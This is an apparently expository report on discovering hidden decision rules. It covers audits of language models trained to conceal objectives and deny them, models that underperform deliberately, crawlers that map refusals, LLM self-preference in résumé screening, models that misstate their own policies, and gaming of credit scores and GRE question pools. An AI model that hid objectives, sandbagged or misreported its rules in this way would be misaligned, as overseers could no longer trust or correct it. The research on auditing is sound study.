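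The test may be too sensitive for an auditor, because Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it. If the shop changed its refund prompt overnight, the test might detect the change but not show whether the shop had added a lawyer clause or corrected its spelling. An auditor who ran the test daily with a threshold of 0.05 could also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

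### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how often auditors find a hidden objective by planting one in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

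*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but customers never see the training data either. *AuditBench* also cites a later exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

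In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, without revealing what the code meant. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denied knowing the user's gender.

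A smaller language model acted as auditor. It knew what type of secret to look for and had to guess it from a single exchange. Cywiński and colleagues used 1,000 test exchanges for each model that hid a word or gender, and 1,600 for the coded instruction. A model's refusal to answer a direct question gave the auditor no clue. In the most effective methods, the auditor wrote part of the text and the model continued it. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. They were largely ineffective for the secret word.

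The pattern can reverse in ordinary use. The word is often easy to guess because all the model's hints are about it. The gender assumption is harder to spot because advice that suits a woman just looks like good advice to a woman. So a rule that is hard to uncover through direct questioning may still show in normal conversation, and vice versa.

AuditBench covers a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

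With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model generated varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It required more control over the target's input than a normal chat window allows, but no access to the target's internals. Tools that used such access were less effective. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on them averaged 22.2% across all tools, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group.

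The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in many conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent had little reason to claim that it worked there. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation helped. The imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the model's four versions.

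The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer even with good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for excessive agreeableness. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so a stronger investigator might do better, though ten guesses per run is generous.

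### Listing the subjects a model refuses

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that tries to list every subject a model refuses to discuss. It gets the model to name sensitive subjects and, like a web crawler, uses each new one as a starting point for finding more. To check the model's claims against its behaviour, the program generates six requests about each subject and keeps the subject only if the model refuses at least half the time.

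Rager and colleagues measured how much the crawler misses by testing it on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose rules are known because its developers published its safety training data. The data covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's results by category, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28. The crawler was more useful on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

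In the category results, both methods missed the same six Tulu-3 topics, including users sharing a dream and limits on style and length. Some of these misses may not be crawler failures, because a model does not necessarily refuse everything it was trained to refuse.

Rager and colleagues do not estimate how many topics the crawler missed in closed models, which have no public training list. One could adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations, which multiplies the sizes of two separate catches and divides by the number of fish that appear in both. For Tulu-3, this gives 30 × 28 / 28 = 30 topics, the same number the crawler found, even though it had missed one topic in six. The method assumes that the catches are independent, but topics that are hard to find in one way are often hard to find in another.

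### Criteria that nobody wrote

The crawler's results don't show whether a developer intended a refusal. Perplexity, an AI search company, had released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it said was free of political censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the full version refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full version but was serving customers the compressed one. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

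Researchers have also found unwritten criteria in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose which was stronger.

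Xu and colleagues measured bias as the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the human-written one. After adjusting for measurable differences in the writing, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models. A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own version about 91 times in 100. They also simulated a shortlist in which five human-written and five AI-written versions of the same résumés competed for four interviews. Applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation.

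The models preferred their own writing without being prompted to. When Xu and colleagues instructed them to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, this bias fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the effect may be a preference for a certain style, whoever produces it, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time.

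The effect looks smaller when the evaluator has more information. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, in 414,000 evaluations. When evaluators saw only the letter, the writing models' average effects on the score ranged from −0.53 to +0.45 points. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points, and the strongest preference of any model for its own letters was 0.22 points. By comparison, when evaluators saw only the CV, strong candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

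Small differences still matter when candidates are close. In the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences largely to measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter's meaning matched the job advertisement. They compared only AI-written letters, so their study does not test the preference for AI over human writing that Xu and colleagues found. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that changing a résumé's presentation could also change open models' decisions, even when the evidence of competence stayed the same.

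Applicants can discover and use such a rule without contacting the employer. If the employer screens with a commercial model that anyone can rent, an applicant can have the same model score several drafts and submit the one that scores highest. The employer cannot see or limit these attempts.

The applicant may not need to know which model the employer uses, either. When Pagan and colleagues' evaluators were given only the letters, their rankings of the writing models agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.27 when the evaluators were also given the CV, so knowing the employer's model would be more useful in that case. Choosing a letter this way counts as gaming because it doesn't make the applicant better qualified.

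### Written rules that models ignore

A prompt can also contain rules that have little effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the behaviour of an AI agent for guided reflection with its system prompt. Countable behaviour, such as reply length, changed when the instructions changed. Rules about manner had less effect. The prompt included an instruction to ask gently challenging questions, but the agent did so only 1.2% of the time. More than half the participants completed all four activities without being challenged once.

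*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how to carry out a task involving 50 files. In 60 sessions without added appeals to authority or urgency, on average, six models promised at least 90% of the time to follow the instruction, but none ever followed it. Someone who extracted the genuine instruction and had the model's promise to obey it would still predict its behaviour wrongly.

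The missing part of the rule may come from training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended behaviours that models pick up from their training data, and repeated its tests on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) argues that publishing a prompt may not reveal its effects, so oversight requires testing what it does.

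### Which rules leak

A rule leaks most easily if it changes many answers and the tester knows what to vary. The refund chatbot could have rules at both extremes:

| Rule | How behaviour could reveal it | How well it resists |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot handles refunds on recent orders | A few ordinary questions | Hardly at all |
| The limit is $80 | Ten claims, by bisection | Very little |
| Courteous claims do slightly better | Hundreds of similar claims, some courteous and some curt | Moderately |
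| Claims that mention a lawyer go to staff | One claim, if the tester thinks of the word | Well, until someone gets a hint |
| "Be gently sceptical", which the model ignores | No test would reveal it | Completely, but it has no effect on decisions |

A mild preference takes many more tests to detect than a sharp limit. Suppose the chatbot approves 60% of courteous borderline claims and 50% of curt ones. A tester would need nearly 400 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor with a test account could submit that many, but one customer with real orders could not. Neither could find a cryptographic trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described.

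### What a model reports about its own rules

Asking a model what its rules are would be quicker than inferring them from its behaviour. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, then compared the descriptions with 47,496 responses to test prompts. The consistency score was the share of cases in which a model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over the categories.

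| Model | Consistency | Categories in which it claimed to refuse every request | Categories without a testable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 34 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 36 | 0 |

In the 36 categories where Llama's stated rule was to refuse everything, its behaviour matched the rule only 21% of the time. A user who relied on these descriptions would often have been wrong, although the low scores partly reflect how easily rewording gets past a model's refusals. The tests included 9,000 altered versions of 450 harmful requests, and Llama refused 56% of the originals but only 19% of the altered versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 also classified the stated rules and judged unclear responses, even though it was one of the models being tested.

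A model that learned its behaviour from examples may have no written rules to draw on, so when asked for its rules it may give a generic self-description, like many that Zheng et al. collected. Developers can also train a model to deny a rule it follows, as Cywiński et al. and Sheshadri et al. did.

Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to try to make them more honest, but the models often reported faults they did not have. The investigating agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

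Self-descriptions can still provide ideas to test, as they did for most of Tulu-3's refused topics. A customer could ask the refund chatbot whether it treats any claims differently. If it mentions legal threats, she has a hint to test, but if it says it treats all claims alike, she has learned almost nothing.

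## Experiments on people who know, or must guess, the rule

A customer who asks a chatbot about its rules can test the answer. But most people who apply for a loan or a job get one try, so they act on what someone has told them or on a guess. Several experiments have tested the formal models' assumptions about how people behave in each case.

### Scoring phone use in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. The app imitated those that lend small sums in Kenya based on similar data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app instead predicted a personal characteristic, such as income, and paid participants every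 week according to the prediction.

The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and used their phones as usual.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour at a rate set at random, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. A Kenyan shilling was then worth about one US cent.
3. In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app took them for, say, a high earner. Some learned only which characteristic the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

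The researchers also compared an ordinary formula with one adjusted to allow for gaming in the complex weeks. They produced the ordinary formula with LASSO, a standard method that selects a few features that predict well and gives each a weight.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

To build the adjusted rule, Björkegren and colleagues first had to estimate each behaviour's manipulation cost, which is what it costs a person to change that behaviour by a given amount. They assumed that each further step away from a habit is harder than the last. If someone normally sends *x*₀ texts a week, and the app pays *β* cents per text, then sending *x* texts is worth

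*β* × *x* − ½ × *c* × (*x* − *x*₀)²

where *c* is the manipulation cost. This is largest at *x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*. The control weeks showed what people normally did, and the simple weeks showed how far they moved for a given reward, so the researchers could work out *c*. For texts sent it was about 0.035, which means that a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week. For calls made it was 0.48, so the same reward would produce only two extra calls.

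People also differed in gaming ability, or how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, these differences do more damage than a shift in behaviour that is the same for everyone.

The ordinary method chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, while the adjusted method chooses those that will fit best after people have responded to them. The table shows the two rules for income, in cents per call or text.

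| Behaviour | Manipulation cost | Ordinary weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The ordinary rule deducts 0.395 cents for each text a person sends, because sending few texts helped to predict a high income. But people can easily text less. The model predicts that a typical person who sees this rule will send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week and gain 4.5 cents without having a higher income. It predicts that someone four times as good at gaming the rule will send 45 fewer and gain 18 cents.

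With the adjusted weight of 0.107, the typical person sends three fewer texts and gains a third of a cent, while the skilled one gains 1.3 cents. The weight fell by 73% but the undeserved gain fell by 93%, because a lower weight reduces the incentive to fake texts and makes each faked text count for less. The weight did not fall to zero because texting still helps predict income. Calls kept most of their weight because they are about 14 times as costly to manipulate.

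Estimating these costs took months of paid challenges. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried two cheaper approaches. One was to ask 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The other was to ban the half of the behaviours that were easiest to fake and apply the ordinary method to the rest. They simulated the prediction error of each rule for income if participants could see it:

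- ordinary rule: $3.88
- adjusted rule with guessed costs: $3.64
- ordinary method without the easily faked behaviours: $3.60
- adjusted rule with measured costs: $3.59

A lender could therefore have got most of the benefit by leaving out the features easiest to fake. For intelligence, all four had errors within two cents of each other. The simulations use the researchers' own model of how people respond, which favours the method built on that model.

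### What disclosure cost

In the real complex weeks, the researchers tested rules for eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status. They measured error as the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the payment a person received and the payment their true characteristic called for. The full 1,000 shillings was worth about $10.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
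|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants knew only the characteristic | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed adjusted one would have increased error by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the adjustment removed more than half of the increase caused by disclosure. For income alone, the adjusted rule was also more accurate than the ordinary one when participants saw the formula, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

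The adjusted rule was still more accurate when hidden. Its price of opacity was $3.71 − $4.13, or −42 cents, whereas Ghalme and colleagues found a positive price in their main simulation. One likely reason is that borrowers in the simulation faced a cut-off, where a slightly wrong guess could turn an approval into a rejection. Payments in Kenya rose gradually, so a wrong guess usually changed them only a little.

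The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Some participants had practice, because they had already been paid in simple weeks to change the same behaviours that a later formula used. When the researchers excluded those cases, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed. Disclosure did no measurable harm in that sample, although the estimate for the hidden rule is imprecise. When participants saw the formula, the adjusted rule still had a lower error than the ordinary one, at $4.11. The benefit of the adjustment therefore looks more reliable than the harm from disclosure.

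The researchers also chose characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, which tends to favour cases where gaming matters. Even in unmanipulated data, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income in a simple test. Different analyses of the experiment also produced different figures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) put the two losses at 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) put them at 17% and 6%.

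### Gaming in the wrong direction

Participants who saw only the characteristic had a reason to game the rule but didn't know the formula. On the income challenge, they sent an average of 12.5 more texts a week and made about five fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula sent 17.5 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own, but across the experiment, 61% of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction when the formula was hidden, while 75% went in the right direction when it was visible.

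These wrong guesses did the operator little harm, since the ordinary rule's error was only 3% higher in the weeks when people were guessing than in the control weeks. The guesses hurt participants more, because anyone who sent extra texts to look rich put in effort and received a lower payment as a result.

In Kenya, people guessed in different ways, and their errors partly cancelled out. A guess that most applicants share can distort a test much more, and people seem to share a guess about AI.

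### Guessing what an AI wants

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, the researchers told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a human would. They told neither group the assessment criteria. People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

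In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach as more analytical than those who expected a human, averaging 6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Four similar studies found differences of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations, and a sample representative of the US population gave 0.30.

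These participants had nothing to gain, but the effect also appeared among people who did. Goergen and colleagues offered people places in a paid research pool and asked them to rank four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them. They added up the ranks of the analytical qualities, so the total could run from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom). The median was 18 for people who expected a human and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a small effect with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers also advertised the same event-planning job in two versions on the freelancing site Upwork, where they could not guarantee random assignment. The effect size among the 278 applicants was 0.25.

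Small shifts in how people describe themselves can still change who gets selected. Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, some of them to a different kind of assessor each time. They then applied a hypothetical employer's cut-off, a score above 6 for analytical thinking, and found that 27% of participants would have passed only if they expected an AI to assess them. Some of this could be chance, because people seldom answer the same questions identically twice.

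The same study included a group who described themselves with no assessor. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI.

The effect appears to come from a belief that AI rewards analysis over feeling. It disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. When they told people that algorithms might also focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human. The correction was vague, so people had replaced one guess with another. An employer that wants undistorted answers would have to be more specific, or say nothing that suggests a preferred answer.

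The effect was stronger among younger people, and Goergen and colleagues could no longer detect it above the age of about 62. A shared guess would do little harm to a ranking if everyone adjusted equally, but with this age difference, an employer that used such self-descriptions would rate younger applicants as more analytical partly because they held a stronger belief about AI, or acted on it more.

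These studies measure how much people adjust their answers, but not whether doing so helps them. That depends on what the assessor actually rewards, which the participants did not know.

### Writing for the wrong judge

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. All of them knew the criteria: a caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their captions and half expected a graduate student. For each picture, the top 30% earned a dollar. Both kinds of judge later graded every caption from 0 to 9.

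| | Workers who expected ChatGPT | Workers who expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Grade from humans | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Each group scored slightly lower with its own judge than the other group did. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the human judges and half a point more from ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues suggest that workers expected humans to prefer short, polished captions. If so, workers knew the criteria by name but not how a judge would apply them.

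Other explanations are possible. Workers who expected ChatGPT pasted text about twice as often, and human judges gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. This alone could explain why those workers did better with humans. Almog and colleagues also found that captions written for humans were better than captions of the same length written for ChatGPT. Workers who expected a human reported being happier about a high score, so they may have tried harder.

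Some people don't apply when they can't predict the judge. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), participants wrote job applications and then decided whether to submit them under four arrangements: a human judge, a language model, or one of two combinations. Fewer people applied when a language model was involved, and the drop was larger for women. It was largest for women who had avoided competition in an earlier task, yet this group received the best ratings when the AI judged alone. If they stayed away because they expected to do badly, they guessed wrong and missed a good chance. They may also have disliked being judged by an AI, whatever their chances.

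### Telling applicants what the AI looks for

The Kenya experiment compared a disclosed formula with a hidden one. *From Opacity to Transparency* makes a similar comparison for job interviews, in eight studies. In one experiment, one group learned that a human would evaluate them and a second learned that an AI would. A third group learned that an AI would evaluate them, and also what it would assess, how and why.

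According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, an account of work by Akshat Lakhiwal's team, the third group heard that the system would look at their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and certain keywords, and rate them on teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. The team found that explaining the process curbed the tendency to exaggerate for an AI. People who received the explanation were as authentic as those who expected a human, both by their own account and in how they behaved.

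Disclosure reduced distortion in the interviews but increased it in Kenya. The two experiments disclosed different things. Kenyan participants saw the exact value of each text and could change their payment with a few minutes' effort. The interviewees learned the categories but not the weights, and people can't greatly improve their teamwork just before an interview. A general description can correct a false belief without revealing exactly what to fake. The interview results might have been different if the researchers had given interviewees the list of keywords.

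If the shop with the refund chatbot says that it considers the age and price of an order, honest customers know which facts to provide. Publishing the $80 limit would also show customers how to split a larger claim.

### Small stakes and little time to learn

People in all these experiments had less to gain than they would from a job or a mortgage. Weekly payments in Kenya averaged about $4, similar to a typical digital loan there at the time, and could not exceed about $10. In the researchers' model, a reward ten times as large produces ten times the change in behaviour, so a disclosed rule for larger loans could attract much more gaming, and their adjusted rule would then need new weights.

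The experiments also gave people little time to learn. Each Kenyan challenge lasted a week, and the complex stage ran for eight active weeks. Goergen and colleagues usually saw participants once, or twice a few days apart. Someone who spends a year sending extra texts to look rich has a chance to notice that the payments are going down.

Participants also could not easily work together. In Kenya, the app assigned challenges to each person at random, so two friends might be trying to satisfy different rules in the same week. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later received the hidden version of the same challenge. This kept the comparison clean but removed one of the main ways people learn a secret rule outside an experiment, which is that someone has already seen it.

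## Leaked questions in human tests and AI benchmarks

The owner of a standardised test publishes what it measures, such as vocabulary or algebra, but keeps the questions secret. People who have each seen some of the questions can share what they saw. Someone who hears in advance that the answer to a certain question is 14 can get it right without knowing any more algebra.

### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

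American graduate schools use the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) to help them choose students. Its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), traditionally offered it on paper a few times a year, with different questions each time. In November 1993 ETS introduced an adaptive computer version, which chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, giving harder questions after correct ones. It was about half as long as the paper version. People could take it on almost any day, so ETS had to reuse questions.

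The fullest account of what followed comes from the judge in the resulting lawsuit, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. In May 1994 ETS assured a committee of the New York State Senate that it was using many pools of questions at once. In fact it used a single pool until the end of September 1994, and then a second one. Two ETS test developers had warned before the launch that groups might memorise parts of a pool and combine them, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court documents. (FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests.)

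In August 1994 the head of GRE courses at Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the test and sent three colleagues to do the same. After the second pool of questions came into use, three more employees took the test and reported many of the same questions. Kaplan then sent another 15 people in different parts of the country to take it. By early December it had a list of about 200 questions then in use.

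The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that Kaplan told ETS the list contained 70% to 80% of the questions. If that share and the list's size are both right, the pool held fewer than 300 questions. The first four employees had seen the old pool, so the list came from the other 18. If the software had picked questions evenly, each of them would have needed to remember about 20.

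Kaplan gave ETS the list and demanded that it stop the computerised test. ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days for months afterwards. It also began rotating question pools, wrote new ones faster, and studied how easily people could memorise questions and how much this would raise their scores. In her deposition, ETS's president conceded that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

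ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, although Kaplan had shown the questions only to ETS. Motz wrote that Kaplan would have been within its rights if it had only reported the flaw. But it had also run a publicity campaign, and a court could conclude that it wanted to delay computerised testing until its own courses were ready. The two sides settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again, according to Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*.

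### How quickly a pool leaks

A question's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who see it. If a test draws 30 questions from a pool of 600, the average exposure rate is 30/600, or 5%. If the software picks questions evenly, each test-taker has a 95% chance of not seeing a given question, and the chance that none of 40 test-takers sees it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If all 40 report every question they saw, they will therefore reveal about 87% of the pool.

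Few people can remember 30 questions. If each person recalls only five, the 40 people will reveal

1 − (1 − 5/600)^40 ≈ 28%

of the pool. The next test-taker who studies their list will recognise eight or nine of the 30 questions.

Adaptive tests use some questions more than others because the software picks the question it expects to provide the most information about a person's ability. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* reports simulations in which random selection used questions almost evenly. Fully adaptive selection underused 12% to 16% of the questions in a test where each question measured one ability.

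Suppose that 20 of each person's 30 questions come from a group of 100 favourites and the other ten come from the remaining 500. The average exposure rate is still 5%, but the rate is 20% for the favourites and 2% for the rest. Again, 40 people recall five questions each.

| | Even selection | With 100 favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that two test-takers have in common, on average | 1.5 | 4.2 |
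| Share of the pool revealed | 28% | 23% |
| Questions the next test-taker will recognise | 8.5 | 16 |

The second group reveals less of the pool, but its list is almost twice as useful because it contains the questions the next person is most likely to get. The overlap can be even greater among people of similar ability. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* notes that these people may see a question much more often than its overall exposure rate suggests.

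### Capping exposure

A simple way to spread the load is to pick at random from the several best questions instead of always using the top one. A more precise method, named after Sympson and Hetter, separates selecting a question from showing it. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* explains the idea, which comes down to

P(A) = P(S) × P(A|S)

Here P(S) is the chance that the software selects the question as the best one for a test-taker, P(A|S) is the chance that it then shows it, and P(A) is the exposure rate. If the software selects a question for 40% of people and the designer wants an exposure rate of 20%, P(A|S) must be 0.5. The software then skips the question at random half the times it selects it and moves on to another. This makes other questions come up more often, and some of them may exceed the cap. Designers therefore simulate the test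 many times and adjust the chances until every question stays below it.

In the example with 100 favourites, a 10% cap would give each person ten favourites and 20 other questions. The next test-taker would then recognise fewer than ten questions instead of 16.

Limiting how often each question is used makes a test less precise, because people no longer always get the most informative question. In the simplest model of test answers, the information from a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 for a question the person has a 50% chance of getting right and 0.21 for one with a 70% chance. A test made up of the easier questions would need 36 of them to match 30 ideal ones. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off of this kind among the methods it tested. In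 *Objective Functions for Item Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Duffy tried to limit exposure and preserve precision at the same time, and reports that the new approach worked but had only a small effect.

ETS knew about these methods before the Kaplan case. One of its research reports, *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), had extended the Sympson–Hetter method. But capping how often a question appears only slows a leak. FairTest quotes an ETS test designer who warned that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organised group memorising and sharing the questions.

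Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the exposure controls of the time, a question pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. For instance, if each step up in security required doubling the pool, a pool of 600 questions would have to grow to 4,800 to gain three steps.

The owner can also keep replacing questions. Suppose a new group of 40 people reports five questions each every month, and the software is equally likely to pick any question. At the end of each month, the owner replaces half the pool, choosing at random because it does not know which questions have leaked. The leaked share eventually rises from 22% to 44% during each month and falls back to 22% when the new questions arrive. The test stays useful, but the owner has to write 300 questions a month.

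### What knowing the questions is worth

One of the best estimates of how much leaked questions raise scores comes from the Charité medical school in Berlin. From autumn 2017, the school let students take their exam papers home and published the answers, but kept reusing questions. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* (Appelhaus, Werner and colleagues, 2022) compared students' results on reused questions with earlier students' results when the questions were new. The study covered 10,148 questions in 199 exams. On reused questions that the school had published, the share of correct answers rose by 11 percentage points, from about 72% to 83%. On reused questions that it had kept secret, the share fell by one point.

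The gain is an average over students who had learned a question and students who had not. A student who remembers the right answer should get the question right nearly every time, so the gain is about what we would expect if students had memorised two in five of the published answers. The school's question bank was too large to memorise in full, with roughly 2,000 candidate questions for each exam of 40 to 120 questions. Appelhaus and colleagues expect bigger effects at schools with smaller banks.

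Published questions also separated strong students from weak ones slightly better than new questions did, perhaps because strong students memorised more. So when everyone can get the old papers, a leak may inflate scores without changing the ranking much. This would not hold for a list that only some people can get.

How much test-takers gain from published questions depends on whether the exam reuses them. South Korea's medical licensing exam began publishing its questions but did not reuse them. *Effects of test item disclosure on medical licensing examination* found that the pass rate rose from 95.0% to 96.6%, with no statistically significant drop in the questions' difficulty. The gain also depends on how much material students receive. *Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance* (Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau, 1980), an ETS study of its English test for foreign students, found that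 publishing questions had a greater effect on students who received six old tests than on those who received 12. Both groups seem to have studied for about the same time, so those with 12 tests had less time for each.

Not all studies find a gain. *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations* cites research on the SAT (the American college entrance test) and a Canadian medical exam in which disclosure made little or no difference. But Appelhaus and colleagues point out that the Canadian study covered only 26 questions and 130 people.

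### Organised sharing in 2002

Eight years after Kaplan's experiment, test-takers exploited the same weakness on a much larger scale. In August 2002 ETS announced that people in China, South Korea and Taiwan had been posting memorised GRE questions on websites. Average verbal scores, on a scale from 200 to 800, had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). About 55,000 people a year took the test in the affected places, and ETS did not know how many had used the websites. Other changes between years may have contributed to the rise, but ETS examined scores from more than 40 countries and found nothing suspicious elsewhere.

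Honest test-takers suffered too, because admissions staff could not tell which high scores were genuine. ETS went back to paper tests in these places and planned to use each one only once, according to its statement in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a Chinese notice. The paper tests would run on only two dates the following year, whereas the computerised test had run six days a week.

ETS later planned something similar worldwide. Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* describes a new GRE that would use each question once, start at the same moment around the world and no longer be adaptive. Using each question only once prevents leaks to later test-takers, but it requires everyone to take the test at the same time. *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that ETS abandoned the plan after four years and $12 million because it could not find enough seats and test centres.

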